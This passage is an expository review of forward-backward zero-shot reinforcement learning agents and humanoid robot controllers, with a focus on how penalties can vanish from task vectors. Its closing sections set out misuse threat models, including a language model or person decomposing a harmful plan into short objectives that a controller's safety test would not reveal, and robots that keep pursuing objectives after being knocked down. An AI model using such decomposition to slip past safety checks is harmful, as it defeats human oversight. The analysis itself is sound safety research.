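Even with the right distribution, a small sample causes errors. If the estimated reward is off by at most δ in any state, the agent may lose up to a further 2δ / (1 − γ). Touati and Ollivier show that this part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and grows with the square root of d. A very detailed B can be a disadvantage when samples are few, because the agent may seek out the few states the user graded and treat all others as having no reward.

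To make the agent reach a state g, the user sets z = B(g). The size of the reward doesn't matter for a single goal, so z doesn't need to account for how common g is in the data.

With several goals, it matters that B(g) stands for a reward of 1/ρ(g), which is larger for rarer states. The sum B(g) + B(h) is meant to send the agent to whichever of the two goals is better for it, usually the nearer one. Its Q-values are not the sum of the Q-values for the separate goals, because the agent has to choose between them. If s1 made up half of the data and s2 a quarter, B(s1) + B(s2) would stand for rewards of 2 for s1 and 4 for s2. The agent would go to s2, although the user meant to treat the two alike.

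**Penalties.** A user can ask for a goal and mark some states as forbidden by subtracting their B:

z = B(goal) − λ × (sum of B over the forbidden states)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty and must compensate for differences in how common the states are. The agent weighs this penalty against the reward for reaching the goal, so it may still enter a "forbidden" state. Suppose the discount is 0.9, all states are equally common and the agent can remain at the goal. The direct route enters a forbidden state on the first step and reaches the goal on the second, for a total of 9 − λ. A detour takes five steps longer, for a total of 5.3. An optimal agent will therefore go through the forbidden state if λ is below about 3.7.

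**Demonstrations.** If the training data is evenly spread, rewarding states by how often they appear in a recording amounts to averaging B over the recorded states, as in the last row of the table. In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) found that agents based on successor measures can imitate a behavior almost instantly from a few demonstrations, without further reinforcement learning. The methods they cover include inferring a reward, copying the demonstrator's actions, matching the features of the states visited and treating those states as goals. Tirinzoni and colleagues use recorded human motion during FB training itself.

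*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) describes the version that copies actions. It searches for the z whose policy comes closest to the demonstrator's actions in the recorded states. The search takes seconds to minutes because the networks stay frozen and z is short. Agrawal and colleagues also propose choosing z for the worst case within a set of possible changes to the environment, such as different friction. In their simulations, the resulting policies withstood such changes much better with the same trained networks.

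A demonstration specifies the objective less precisely than a reward function does. In the three-state world, the action a1 is consistent with rewards of 0, 1 and 0 and also with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.9. In a larger world, two task vectors might match the demonstration equally well but lead to different behavior in situations it doesn't include.

### The first experiments

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in four simulated environments, with three training runs for each setting:

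- a maze of four rooms on an 11 × 11 grid
- a continuous maze in which random noise disturbs every move
- a robot arm that has to move its gripper to a given point
- the video game Ms. Pacman, in which the agent sees only the screen and has to reach one of 148 positions without being caught by a monster

In the mazes, the agent collected its data by moving at random. In the other two environments, it mostly followed its own policies for random task vectors.

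For the robot arm and Ms. Pacman, B received only the position of the gripper or of Ms. Pacman, while F received the full state. This makes learning easier, but users can only give the agent reward functions that depend on that position alone. For example, a user could tell Ms. Pacman to stay out of a corridor, but not to keep far away from the monsters. The agent learned to avoid monsters only because being caught ends the game and prevents further visits to any position.

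Touati and Ollivier compared the forward-backward agent with DQN, a standard deep-learning version of Q-learning, which they trained specifically to reach goals. In Ms. Pacman, DQN failed completely until they added hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. They measured how often each agent reached its goal, except in the grid maze, where they measured what fraction of the best possible discounted reward it earned.

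FB improved as d increased, and the best version matched the goal-trained agent. It needed no more data than DQN in any of the environments, and in Ms. Pacman it learned faster than DQN with hindsight replay. This is a good result for an agent not trained specifically to reach goals, but it is a narrow one, because goal-conditioned agents can already do tasks like reaching a single state.

About 100 dimensions were enough for Ms. Pacman, even though the number of possible screens is enormous. One reason may be that reaching goals takes far fewer dimensions than optimizing every reward function. Touati and Ollivier give the example of a ring of positions on which the agent can move left, right or stay. If B consists of the cosine and sine of a position's angle on the ring, and F consists of the same for the position after the move, then F · B is highest for the move that brings the agent closest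 to the goal. Two dimensions are therefore enough for a ring of any size. However, Touati and Ollivier couldn't show that training finds such a compact solution. In the grid maze, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal.

Touati and Ollivier's more distinctive tests used other kinds of rewards. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden positions, go to the nearer of two goals, or choose between a small reward nearby and a larger one far away. For these tasks, they published only example paths and maps of the estimated values, without success rates, a comparison with another method or a count of how often the agent entered a forbidden position. The example paths succeed, although in one of them Ms. Pacman takes a longer route than necessary after a monster appears. The experiments therefore show that an agent can follow a restriction added after training,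 but not how reliably it does.

In their paper's checklist, Touati and Ollivier state that they did not discuss negative societal impacts, because the potential impact of their method is that of reinforcement learning in general. This overlooks the fact that someone can redirect an FB agent with only a new list of numbers, a difference that matters for misuse.

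## Can one agent optimize every objective?

According to Touati and Ollivier's theorem, a forward-backward agent can optimize every objective if F and B exactly reproduce the successor measure of every policy. In February 2026, Zheng and colleagues examined whether an agent can meet that condition. An agent can do so only in very small worlds, because a task vector of practical length can't represent every reward function. An agent that doesn't meet the condition may still do well on many objectives, so it matters which ones it does poorly on and whether the user would notice.

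### How many dimensions an exact agent needs

Touati and Ollivier showed that one dimension per state-action pair is enough. Zheng and colleagues later proved that this many are necessary when B takes a state-action pair as its input. With d dimensions, F · B can produce at most d independent rows of predicted visits (rows are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others), but the successor measure of any policy has as many independent rows as there are state-action pairs.

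In the three-state world, this means nine dimensions. If B depends only on the state, three dimensions are enough. Two are too few because the rows of visits under "go to s1" are (1, 9, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), and none of them is a combination of the other two.

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it has infinitely many state-action pairs and no finite d is exact. A bigger network doesn't help, because the limit comes from the length of the lists that F and B return. Zheng and colleagues used 50 or 128 dimensions in their benchmark experiments.

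They also proved that, with too few dimensions, some reward function that isn't zero everywhere has a task vector of all zeros, so the agent predicts a Q-value of 0 for every action. Multiplying this reward function by a thousand makes the true Q-values a thousand times larger, but the prediction stays at 0, so the error has no upper limit. This is compatible with Touati and Ollivier's error bound, which also grows with the largest reward. The size of the error depends partly on the units of reward. The more serious problem is that an all-zero task vector gives the agent no information about what was requested.

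### A penalty that disappears

Suppose the agent in the three-state world represents states in only two dimensions, with B(s0) = (1, 0), B(s1) = (0, 1) and B(s2) = (0, 0). The data still cover all three states equally, and F predicts visits to s0 and s1 correctly.

| Reward of s0, s1, s2 | Task vector | Agent's action in s0 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1/3) | a1 | a1 |
| 0, 1, 5 | (0, 1/3) | a1 | a2 |
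| 0, 0, −5 | (0, 0) | any | a0 or a1 |
| −1, −1, −5 | (−1/3, −1/3) | a2 | a0 or a1 |

In the third row, the user asks only that the agent stay out of s2. The task vector is zero, and would still be zero with a penalty of 5,000, so all actions look equally good and the agent may go to s2.

The agent does worse in the last row. The user gives s2 a large penalty and every other state a small one, perhaps to save energy. The agent predicts −1 for a0, −10 for a1 and 0 for a2, as if s2 carried no penalty. So it chooses a2, enters the forbidden state and loses 50, when it could have lost only 10. Missing data can also make an agent overlook a penalty, but that isn't the cause here, because a third of this agent's data shows s2.

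A task vector with two entries can't record three separate rewards, so some combination of rewards always has no effect on it, though training wouldn't necessarily drop s2. In a world with 104 states and a 50-dimensional task vector, the user could add any of at least 54 independent reward functions to a request without changing the vector.

A user can check whether a penalty has any effect by calculating the task vector with and without it before the agent moves. If the two vectors are identical, the penalty has no effect. Even if they differ, the agent may still disobey the prohibition, so it needs further testing.

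A penalty can get lost even when the agent has enough dimensions. In their benchmark experiments, Zheng and colleagues followed earlier work and weighted each sampled state by an exponential function of its reward, e^(τr), before averaging, which emphasizes the states with the highest rewards. With τ = 3, one of the lower settings they used, and rewards of 0, 1 and −5, s2 gets about one 66-millionth of the weight of s1, so the task vector is practically the same as for rewards of 0, 1 and 0. People who want an agent to respect penalties therefore have reason to check how the software calculates the task vector.

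### Does training find the right F and B?

For methods that estimate the Q-values of a fixed policy, a standard proof shows that repeated exact updates converge to the correct values. Updating any two sets of estimates multiplies the largest gap between them by at most the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a gap of 10 shrinks to 9 or less. Repeated updates therefore bring all estimates to the same values.

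Zheng and colleagues showed that the FB update lacks this property. Suppose we rotate F and B together to get a second pair. Both pairs predict the same visits, so the gap between them is zero. But the agent chooses its actions by multiplying F by z, and if z stays the same, the rotated F may favor a different action. The next update then uses different future behavior for each pair, so their predictions no longer match. The proof fails because the predictions and the policy depend on each other. Training might still converge, but Zheng and colleagues leave that question open.

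They also trained FB in the three-state world, with nine dimensions, so that having too few couldn't cause any error. They gave the agent the exact successor measure of each policy as a target, so it didn't have to estimate visits from samples. After 100,000 training steps, the predictions were still slightly wrong, and the policies differed slightly from the best ones. Doubling every reward, for example, should double the Q-values, but the predictions didn't quite follow such changes. The errors persisted with other learning rates and network designs, and in a second world of five states arranged in a ring.

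These errors are small, and they don't prove that training fails to converge. F has to change abruptly wherever the best policy changes. In the three-state world with three dimensions, its output for waiting jumps from (3, 27, 0) to (30, 0, 0) when "stay in s0" replaces "go to s1" as the best policy, and a smooth network can only approximate such a jump. The researchers also had the agent choose actions with some randomness, which by itself prevents an exact match. The errors remained when they varied the amount of randomness.

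### A simpler method that gives up optimality

Zheng and colleagues' alternative, one-step FB, predicts visits only under the policy that collected the data. F no longer takes z as an input, so the predictions don't depend on the policy the agent is learning. When the agent receives an objective, it takes the action with the highest F(s, a) · z. This is the best action if the agent will behave like the data collector from then on. In the three-state world, the errors of one-step FB fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps, but its task was easier because it had to predict visits under one policy instead of infinitely many.

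Even a perfectly trained one-step agent can choose badly. Suppose the data collector picked its actions at random.

| First action in s0 | Visits to s0, s1, s2 | Value for rewards 0, 1, 0.5 | Value for rewards 1, 0, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 1.4, 4.3, 4.3 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| a1 | 0, 10, 0 | 10 | 0 |
| a2 | 0, 0, 10 | 5 | 5 |

For the first objective, the agent correctly takes a1. For the second, an exact FB agent would stay in s0 and earn 10, but this agent goes to s2 and earns 5. It undervalues staying because a random agent would soon leave s0.

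On harder problems, easier training often makes up for this loss. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods in ten simulated domains, each with four or five tasks. The first four scores in the table are total rewards, out of 250 for the robot arm and 1,000 for the other three. The rest are success rates.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 0.95 |
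| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 1.39 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 2.62 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 2.20 |
| Large maze | 25% | 30% | 1.20 |
| Maze with teleports | 16% | 11% | 0.69 |
| Moving a cube | 2% | 3% | 1.50 |
| Scene with several objects | 6% | 8% | 1.33 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12% | 14% | 1.17 |
| Scene, from images | 13% | 16% | 1.23 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 24% in the abstract, but in the results section they say one-step FB outperforms FB by a factor of 1.4. The second figure matches the mean of the ten ratios, which is 1.43. They don't explain how they got the first, and it doesn't follow from the table, where the median ratio is 1.28 and the total of the raw scores rises by 50%. Both averages hide large differences. The quadruped and the robot arm account for most of the gain, and raising the success rate for moving a cube from 2% to 3% counts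 as a 50% improvement.

In 2022, Touati and colleagues compared FB with successor features built in many different ways and found FB the most consistent. With good data, it reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on the test rewards. But in Zheng and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, no method did best everywhere, and FB came last on the quadruped. ICVF, which learns features from the data first and then trains policies on them, did best on the walker, with a score of 619.

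### Training favors some objectives over others

An agent with a short task vector gives many reward functions the same vector, so it has to follow the same policy for all of them. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) showed that the policy with the highest average value over such a group is the optimal policy for the group's average reward. This is because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the group equals its value for the average reward.

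That average depends on the reward prior. Ollivier's main example is a white-noise prior, which draws each state's reward independently from a bell curve centered on zero. If the reward is 0 in s0 and 1 in s1, the two-dimensional agent that is blind to s2 gets the task vector (0, 1/3) whatever the reward in s2. Under white noise, the reward in s2 averages zero, so the average of these reward functions is 0, 1, 0. The agent therefore does best on average by acting as if the reward in s2 were zero.

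Ollivier proved the general version for task vectors that are linear in the reward, as in successor features and FB. Under white noise, the best policy is the optimal one for the part of the reward that the features can express. Successor-feature agents aim for this policy, and so does FB if its training is perfect. The theorem justifies this way of using linear task vectors, but it doesn't rule out that a nonlinear task vector could do better.

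White noise is an odd model of what people want, because neighboring states usually have similar rewards and some states are much more likely to be forbidden than desired. Suppose developers expected users to give s2 a reward of −5 on average. By Ollivier's argument, the agent should then act on rewards of 0, 1 and −5 and avoid s2 by default, even though it can't read the user's instructions about s2. A white noise prior doesn't build in this caution because it treats good and bad rewards as equally likely.

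The features that are best on average can be very narrow. Ollivier considers an agent that can jump to any state and has a single feature. Under a white-noise prior, the best feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else. The agent goes to whichever of those two states has the higher reward and ignores the rewards of all the others. Smoother Gaussian priors only change which two states it compares. Ollivier suggests mixing in other priors, such as single goals or scattered goals with random weights, or penalizing large differences in performance between tasks, but doesn't test either idea in experiments.

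FB's developers usually choose the directions of its training task vectors at random, and this choice shapes its reward prior. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of the resulting tasks teach the agent little. Physics limits what a robot can do, so its behaviors differ along only some directions of the feature space, and a random task mostly rewards differences along the others. They proved that, for a random task vector of length 1, the average variance in reward between policies is V / d, where V is the total variance in the features that the policies accumulate and d is the number of dimensions. If V stays the same, the variance in reward shrinks as d grows, until good and bad policies earn almost the same reward and noise in training hides the difference.

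Bendib and colleagues therefore take their training tasks from the data. They take a random segment of a recorded trajectory, add up its discounted features and rescale the result to length 1. Of all task vectors of that length, this one gives that segment the highest score. Performance on new tasks rose by an average of 20% across several environments and methods.

This moves the reward prior towards things that the data collectors already did. That works well for benchmarks, which mostly ask for recognizable behaviors such as walking or jumping, but it may work less well for prohibitions. In the three-state world with one feature per state, every task vector made this way has only positive or zero entries, so the agent would never train on a task that penalizes s2. Learned features can be negative, so the effect in a real system is harder to predict.

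### Mistakes in translating the objective

When the features can't express a reward function exactly, the agent needs the most useful approximation. The usual method is least-squares linear regression, which finds the closest fit. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang et al., 2026) argues that this is the wrong target, because a close fit can still rank the states in the wrong order.

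Suppose the agent in the three-state world has one feature, which equals 3 in s0, 1 in s1 and 2 in s2. The user wants the agent to go to s1 and supplies rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Least squares gives the feature a weight of 1/14, which predicts rewards of about 0.21, 0.07 and 0.14. The predicted reward is lowest in s1, so the agent stays in s0. A weight of −1 predicts rewards of −3, −1 and −2. These fit the supplied rewards far worse, but the highest is in s1, so the agent goes there.

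Tu and colleagues proved that the loss from using an approximate reward function is at most

difference in visits × largest error in the reward

The first factor compares the optimal policies for the approximate and true rewards. The loss is zero if the approximate rewards match the true ones, or if they are wrong but lead to the same behavior. Least squares addresses only the second factor.

The replacement, BLS, starts from the least-squares solution and divides the sampled states into a high-reward and a low-reward group. It then adjusts the task vector to raise the predicted rewards of the high-reward group above those of the low-reward group, while limiting how far the predictions move from the least-squares ones. This takes about a second and leaves the trained networks unchanged. On nine navigation and manipulation problems, the average success rate rose from 28.7% to 35.1% across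 five ways of learning features, and from 40.8% to 44.8% for FB alone. BLS also improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid.

Adding dimensions doesn't by itself solve the problem of vanishing objectives. In one test with a fixed number of graded states, an agent using least squares reached its goals in a maze 74% of the time with 50 dimensions, but only 9% with 500. An agent using BLS reached them 80% of the time with 500 dimensions.

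BLS has its own weakness with penalties. A state with a reward of 0 and a state with a reward of −100 can both fall into the low-reward group, and the step that separates the groups treats all states in a group alike. Only the link to the least-squares solution preserves the difference. Tu and colleagues found that tasks with rare rewards do best when this link is weak, so a setting that helps an agent find a goal could also weaken the effect of a penalty meant to forbid a state.

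### Gaps in the data

Zero-shot agents often learn from a fixed set of recordings, but they have to predict the results of policies that nobody has run. If those policies take actions that the recordings don't contain, the network has to extrapolate. The agent then tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated, and each update spreads the error to earlier states.

In 2023, Jeen and colleagues showed that performance suffers when the dataset is small and lacks variety. They made FB more conservative by lowering its predictions for actions missing from the data. BREEZE, a method from 2025, keeps the policy close to the recorded actions and learns values from those actions only.

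*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the problem while the agent learns its features. The network learns to predict its own internal description of the next few states from the current state and the recorded actions, so it doesn't have to guess what an untried policy would do. Without a further constraint, the descriptions of different states grew more alike during training, which reduces the range of rewards they can express, so Jajoo and colleagues added a term that keeps them distinct. They report that their agent still succeeds with data that cover little of the environment, where earlier methods do poorly. The policies still learn from predicted visits, so untried actions still cause some difficulty.

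Zheng and colleagues also varied the data in two mazes. Worse coverage of low-reward areas hardly affected the performance of FB or one-step FB, but recordings of very inefficient behavior lowered it for both. The first result is less reassuring for safety, because users would put their penalties in low-reward areas.

### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Even an exact FB agent can't pursue every goal, because some goals aren't sums of rewards. Suppose s1 is worth 1 and s2 is worth 2, but the user wants at most 3 of the 10 expected discounted visits to be to s2. The best policy takes a2 with 30% probability and a1 otherwise, for an expected total of 13. Penalizing visits to s2 can't make an ordinary FB agent do this. If the penalty is below 1, the agent always goes to s2, and if it is above 1, the agent always goes to s1. At exactly 1, both are equally good, so the agent has no reason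 to mix them in the right proportion.

Other examples are exploring as widely as possible and matching the full range of a demonstrator's behavior. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of FB for such goals. Soft FB adds a bonus for random behavior during training, and the length of the task vector determines the bonus's weight. A vector of zeros makes the agent act completely at random, while a vector close to the maximum length of 1 makes it almost predictable. If a penalty on s2 disappeared from the task vector, a Soft FB agent in s0 would therefore take a2 a third of the time.

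Bagatella and colleagues proved that an exact Soft FB agent has a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any objective that depends smoothly on the expected visits. The theorem doesn't say how to find that policy. In their simple test environment, they drew 1,024 task vectors at random, predicted the visits under each and kept the one that scored best. This search requires no further training, but ordinary rewards need only a single calculation. In continuous worlds, exactness again requires infinitely many dimensions.

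In that environment, the agent chooses a point on a plane and stays there. Soft FB scored 0.90 for exploration, compared with 0.37 for FB. The two did equally well on ordinary rewards. On simulated robots, Soft FB matched or exceeded FB on ordinary rewards when it acted with little randomness.

The test with a constraint was less conclusive. FB scored 0, and so did Soft FB when it used F and B to predict the visits. Soft FB averaged 0.65 when a separate network predicted the visits, but over only three training runs and with a margin of error of 0.52.

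## What have these agents been shown to do?

A zero-shot agent that succeeds in mazes and on simple simulated robots may still fail to control a complicated body. A humanoid has dozens of joints and falls over if it moves them badly, so an agent that practices random task vectors collects little data on standing or walking. Plain FB training also doesn't steer the agent toward useful policies. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that FB agents with a short task vector and poor data tend to collapse to a few policies, which do badly on the tasks people care about.

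### Adding human movement to training

Tirinzoni and colleagues' solution, forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularization (FB-CPR), adds recordings of human movement to the training. The recordings show the positions of the body but not the forces that produced them, so the agent can't copy the actions.

The agent turns each recording into a task vector by averaging B over its states, just as it would for a user's demonstration. It then practices in a simulator with task vectors from three sources: the recordings, single states it has already visited, and random directions. Meanwhile, another network, the discriminator, receives pairs of a body state and a task vector. It estimates the probability D that a pair comes from the recordings and not from the agent's own practice. The agent gets an extra reward of

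log(D / (1 − D))

With a perfect discriminator, D / (1 − D) is how many times more common the pair is in the recordings than in the agent's behavior. The extra reward is about 2.2 if D is 0.9, zero if D is 0.5 and about −2.2 if D is 0.1. A further network learns Q_D, the Q-value for this extra reward, and the policy is trained to choose the action with the highest

F(s, a, z) · z + α Q_D(s, a, z)

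where α sets the strength of the pull towards human movement.

Because the discriminator also receives the task vector, a crawling posture earns little reward when that vector encodes walking, even though people crawl in some recordings. When the researchers hid the task vector from the discriminator, the agent got worse at following motions but did about as well on reward functions. Removing F · z from the formula made the agent worse at both. The researchers also trained an FB agent offline on all 30 million steps that an FB-CPR agent had collected. The FB agent did much worse than the FB-CPR agent, so better data alone can't explain the improvement.

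An FB-CPR agent's trained policy favors human-like movement, and a user can't remove that bias by changing the objective. Touati and Ollivier's optimality theorem doesn't cover the agent, because its actions no longer maximize F · z alone.

### How well Meta Motivo performs

Meta released Meta Motivo, the humanoid trained with FB-CPR, in December 2024 and published the paper in April 2025. Anyone can download the trained model, including people who might misuse it. Its body is a simulated human skeleton with 23 movable parts, which the agent controls 30 times a second. The training recordings are 8,902 motions from AMASS, a large motion-capture collection, and last about 29 hours in total. The researchers left out motions in which people interact with objects.

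The agent was tested on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 motions it had not trained on. It was compared with specialist agents trained from scratch for each task. The specialists for rewards and poses were trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method, and those for motions with PHC, a motion-tracking method.

| Test | Specialist | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
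|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 250 | 152 | 180 |
| Target poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| New motions followed to the end | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The smaller model averaged 73% of the specialists' performance across all measures. This is impressive for an agent with no training on the individual tasks, but it missed half of the poses.

Fifty human evaluators also watched clips of the smaller model and TD3. On the reward tasks, they judged that the two succeeded about equally often, although TD3 had collected more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this to reward functions that leave much unspecified. For example, a reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to hold the arms, so TD3 may do anything with them, while Meta Motivo holds them the way people habitually did in the recordings. This makes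 careless requests safer only to the extent that those habits suit the situation.

Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds to process a reward function and carry out 300 steps. A planner with access to the simulator earned 18% more reward, but took at least 30 minutes.

The agent performs poorly on movements unlike those in the recordings, especially on the ground, and it sometimes falls or stands unnaturally. It senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or handle an object. Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest adding perception, but warn that harder tasks might then require planning or fast learning while the agent is in use.

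### From simulation to a real robot

Li and colleagues trained BFM-Zero in simulation with an extended version of FB-CPR, then ran it on a real Unitree G1 robot with 29 motorized joints. They used 40 motion recordings, each several minutes long and adapted to the robot's body.

A simulator provides exact information that the robot's sensors can't, such as the height of its body and the speed of every limb. F, B and the networks that learn Q-values used this privileged information in training. The policy network, which has to run on the robot, received only the joint positions and speeds, the body's rotation and the direction of gravity, along with a short history of these readings and its actions. To prepare the policy network for real physics, the researchers varied the robot's mass, friction and other properties, added sensor noise and pushed the simulated robot. They also trained a penalty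 critic, a network that learns the Q-value of penalties for damaging movements.

Li and colleagues compared the deployable agent with an idealized one whose policy also had the privileged information and whose simulated physics never varied. The deployable agent was 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximizing rewards. Both the information and the physics differed, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The researchers partly blame their reward functions, which give reward in few states, so small mistakes greatly reduce the reward an agent receives.

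Task inference can also make the agent unreliable. The agent calculates the task vector from a random sample of stored states, so entering the same reward function twice can produce two different policies. For one of the two reward functions Li and colleagues examined in detail, most repetitions did well but a few did very badly. Testing a reward function once therefore doesn't test every policy it might produce.

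On the real robot, the same network accepted all three kinds of prompt. The robot followed dances, sports movements and motions extracted from ordinary video. When given a pose it couldn't reach, it settled into a natural pose close to the target. Reward functions made it walk at a set speed, sit, crouch or raise its arms, and adding two reward functions made it walk backward with its arms up. Li and colleagues present these results as demonstrations on selected tasks and give no success rates for them.

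The robot also recovered from kicks and hard pushes. After someone pulled it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its target pose, with the same task vector throughout. This resilience makes the robot more useful, but it also means that knocking it over doesn't cancel its objective, so an operator needs a separate way to stop it.

If the first task vector isn't good enough, a search can improve it without changing the network. Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to a robot's torso and had the robot stand on one leg. With the original task vector, it lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They then tested many task vectors in simulation, repeatedly drawing new ones close to the best. With the resulting vector, the real robot kept its balance for more than 15 seconds. A similar search reduced the error in following a leap by about 29% on a surface with different friction.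 These results are few-shot rather than zero-shot, since the search requires practice on the task. They also show that a determined user can get better performance from the same network than an agent's first attempt at an objective suggests.

### Exploring without recorded movement

Most robots have no large motion capture datasets. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained an FB agent for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, without any recordings. When the agent explored with random task vectors, its data became less varied and it learned to drag its feet. Penalizing unnatural movement improved its gait but reduced exploration further, probably because standing still avoids most penalties.

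The FB-MEBE method keeps the penalties and estimates how often the agent has visited each kind of state. It picks rarely visited states and sets z = B(s) to send the agent back to them, so the agent gradually reaches a wider range of states. In simulation, it did best on average across 17 walking tasks, with the largest advantage at high speeds. The policies also ran on the real robot, where an operator controlled speed, tilt and height with a joystick.

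The developers still had to choose what the agent should explore. They measured a behavior's rarity by horizontal speed for the walking tasks and by the body's tilt for the orientation tasks. The agent got better at large tilts but did worse than simpler methods at small ones. Exploration therefore also shapes the reward prior, because practicing unusual behavior can make the agent worse at ordinary requests.

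### Terrain, boxes and arrival times

In the autumn of 2026, three groups removed some of the limits that Tirinzoni and colleagues had described. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a G1 robot a depth camera. B still receives only the state of the body, so "walk forward" has the same task vector on a flat floor and on stairs. F and the policy also receive terrain information, and the robot adjusts its steps to the terrain. In simulation, it recovered from pushes in 61% of trials with unfamiliar motions, compared with 17% for an FB controller that couldn't sense the terrain. The real robot climbed stairs and stepped over a block to keep its balance.

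Because a task vector alone didn't control direction and progress well enough, Wang and colleagues also gave the policy a target heading and speed as separate inputs. Without the speed input, the robot tended to step in place in front of obstacles.

*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a box's position, movement and contact with the robot's hands to the state, so a user can reward the agent for where the box is. The table gives success rates in simulation, including trials in which the researchers knocked the robot over halfway through. OmniContact is an earlier system that plans intermediate movements.

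| Task | I-BFM | I-BFM after a fall | OmniContact | OmniContact after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a box | 94% | 89% | 93% | 1% |
| Push a box | 75% | 74% | 42% | 3% |
| Kick a box | 70% | 60% | 1% | 0% |

The recovery results are striking, but people did much of the planning. Han and colleagues divided each task into phases, such as approaching, lifting and putting down, and wrote a reward function for each. The system switched between the corresponding task vectors based on distance to the box, contact with it and progress. In another demonstration, they specified only the box's final state, and the robot walked to the box, lifted it and carried it to the goal. That demonstration is better evidence that the agent can organize several steps itself, but they report no success rate. The carrying test was also easier than carrying a box in a real room, because the simulated robot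 could pass through the platforms that held the box. On the real robot, they used a 0.7 kg box in a space with motion-capture cameras.

In *S-BFM*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach a given pose at a given place and time. After FB training, they froze B and the policy and trained a second controller, which picks a new task vector at every step based on the goal and the time left. In simulation, the agent reached 75% of fixed goals, compared with 44% for their reproduction of an earlier method. The agent held the goal for five seconds in only 35% of trials. They also ran it on a full-size humanoid, the AGIBOT A3, which moved from one starting pose to five different targets.

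### Does more data or computing power help?

The larger Meta Motivo model did considerably better than the smaller one on rewards and poses, but hardly any better at following motions to the end. When the amount of motion data was varied, larger networks benefited more from the additional recordings. These tests covered only two or three network sizes, which is too few to establish a general rule, and Li and colleagues list scaling laws for these agents as future work.

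In the most detailed scaling study, *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of controller, a network that learns to copy reference motions through ordinary reinforcement learning. They also call it a behavior foundation model, but a user has to specify where some or all of the body should go, whereas an FB agent needs only a reward function.

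Zeng and colleagues used up to 102 million frames of human motion, or about 570 hours. Tripling the recordings from a single source helped little. Adding other sources helped a lot with unfamiliar kinds of motion, but hardly at all with motions from the original source. Larger networks brought diminishing returns. FB agents may also benefit more from variety than from volume, since their abilities depend on the motions in their training data, but nobody has tested this at a similar scale.

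*CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches to reduce the computation needed to add new robots. FB training takes more than 100 GPU-hours per robot, and each run produces task vectors unrelated to those from other runs. Do and colleagues adapted the same human motions to several humanoids and trained one encoder to give each frame the task vector that BFM-Zero's B assigns to it. This took less than one GPU-hour. They then trained a motion-tracking policy for each robot, which took about 10 more GPU-hours. The new robots accepted motions, poses and all 41 reward functions in the test. But their policies were trained only to track motions, so FB's guarantees about maximizing reward don't carry over to them.

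### What these abilities mean for threat models

These agents can already turn many different objectives into movement, including on stairs and while holding a box, so a person who wanted to use one to cause harm wouldn't need to know how to program a walking robot.

The objectives concern the robot's body, its position or a box. None of these agents has a state variable for a bystander, so a user can't write a reward function that rewards the robot for approaching a particular person or keeping away from one. A user could still steer the robot to a place where someone is standing.

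The tests were also short. Meta Motivo's and BFM-Zero's reward tasks lasted 10 seconds, the four-legged robot's lasted 5 seconds, and the box tasks lasted at most a minute. No experiment required an agent to pursue an objective for hours in an unfamiliar place, gather resources or anticipate how people would respond. So far, then, no experiment supports a threat model in which such an agent carries out its own long plan in the open world.

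Another system could supply the plan. *OMG* (2026), which presents a generator that turns language, audio and human movement into motions for a robot, describes Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero as working close to low-level execution. A person, a program or a language model could break a long task into short objectives and send them to the agent one at a time, much as Han and colleagues did by hand. The combined system could then pursue harmful plans far beyond what the movement controller could carry out alone, and a safety test of the controller would not reveal them.

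## If the agent has no objective of its own, can its goals still be misaligned?

Safety researchers often split the problem of giving an AI the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing an objective that reflects what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than another goal it picked up in training. An agent that receives its objective after training seems to face only the outer problem, because nobody trained it toward a goal that could have gone wrong. The hope that such agents avoid the inner problem comes from several sources, most of which concern systems far more capable than a walking robot.

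### The case for separating ability from goals

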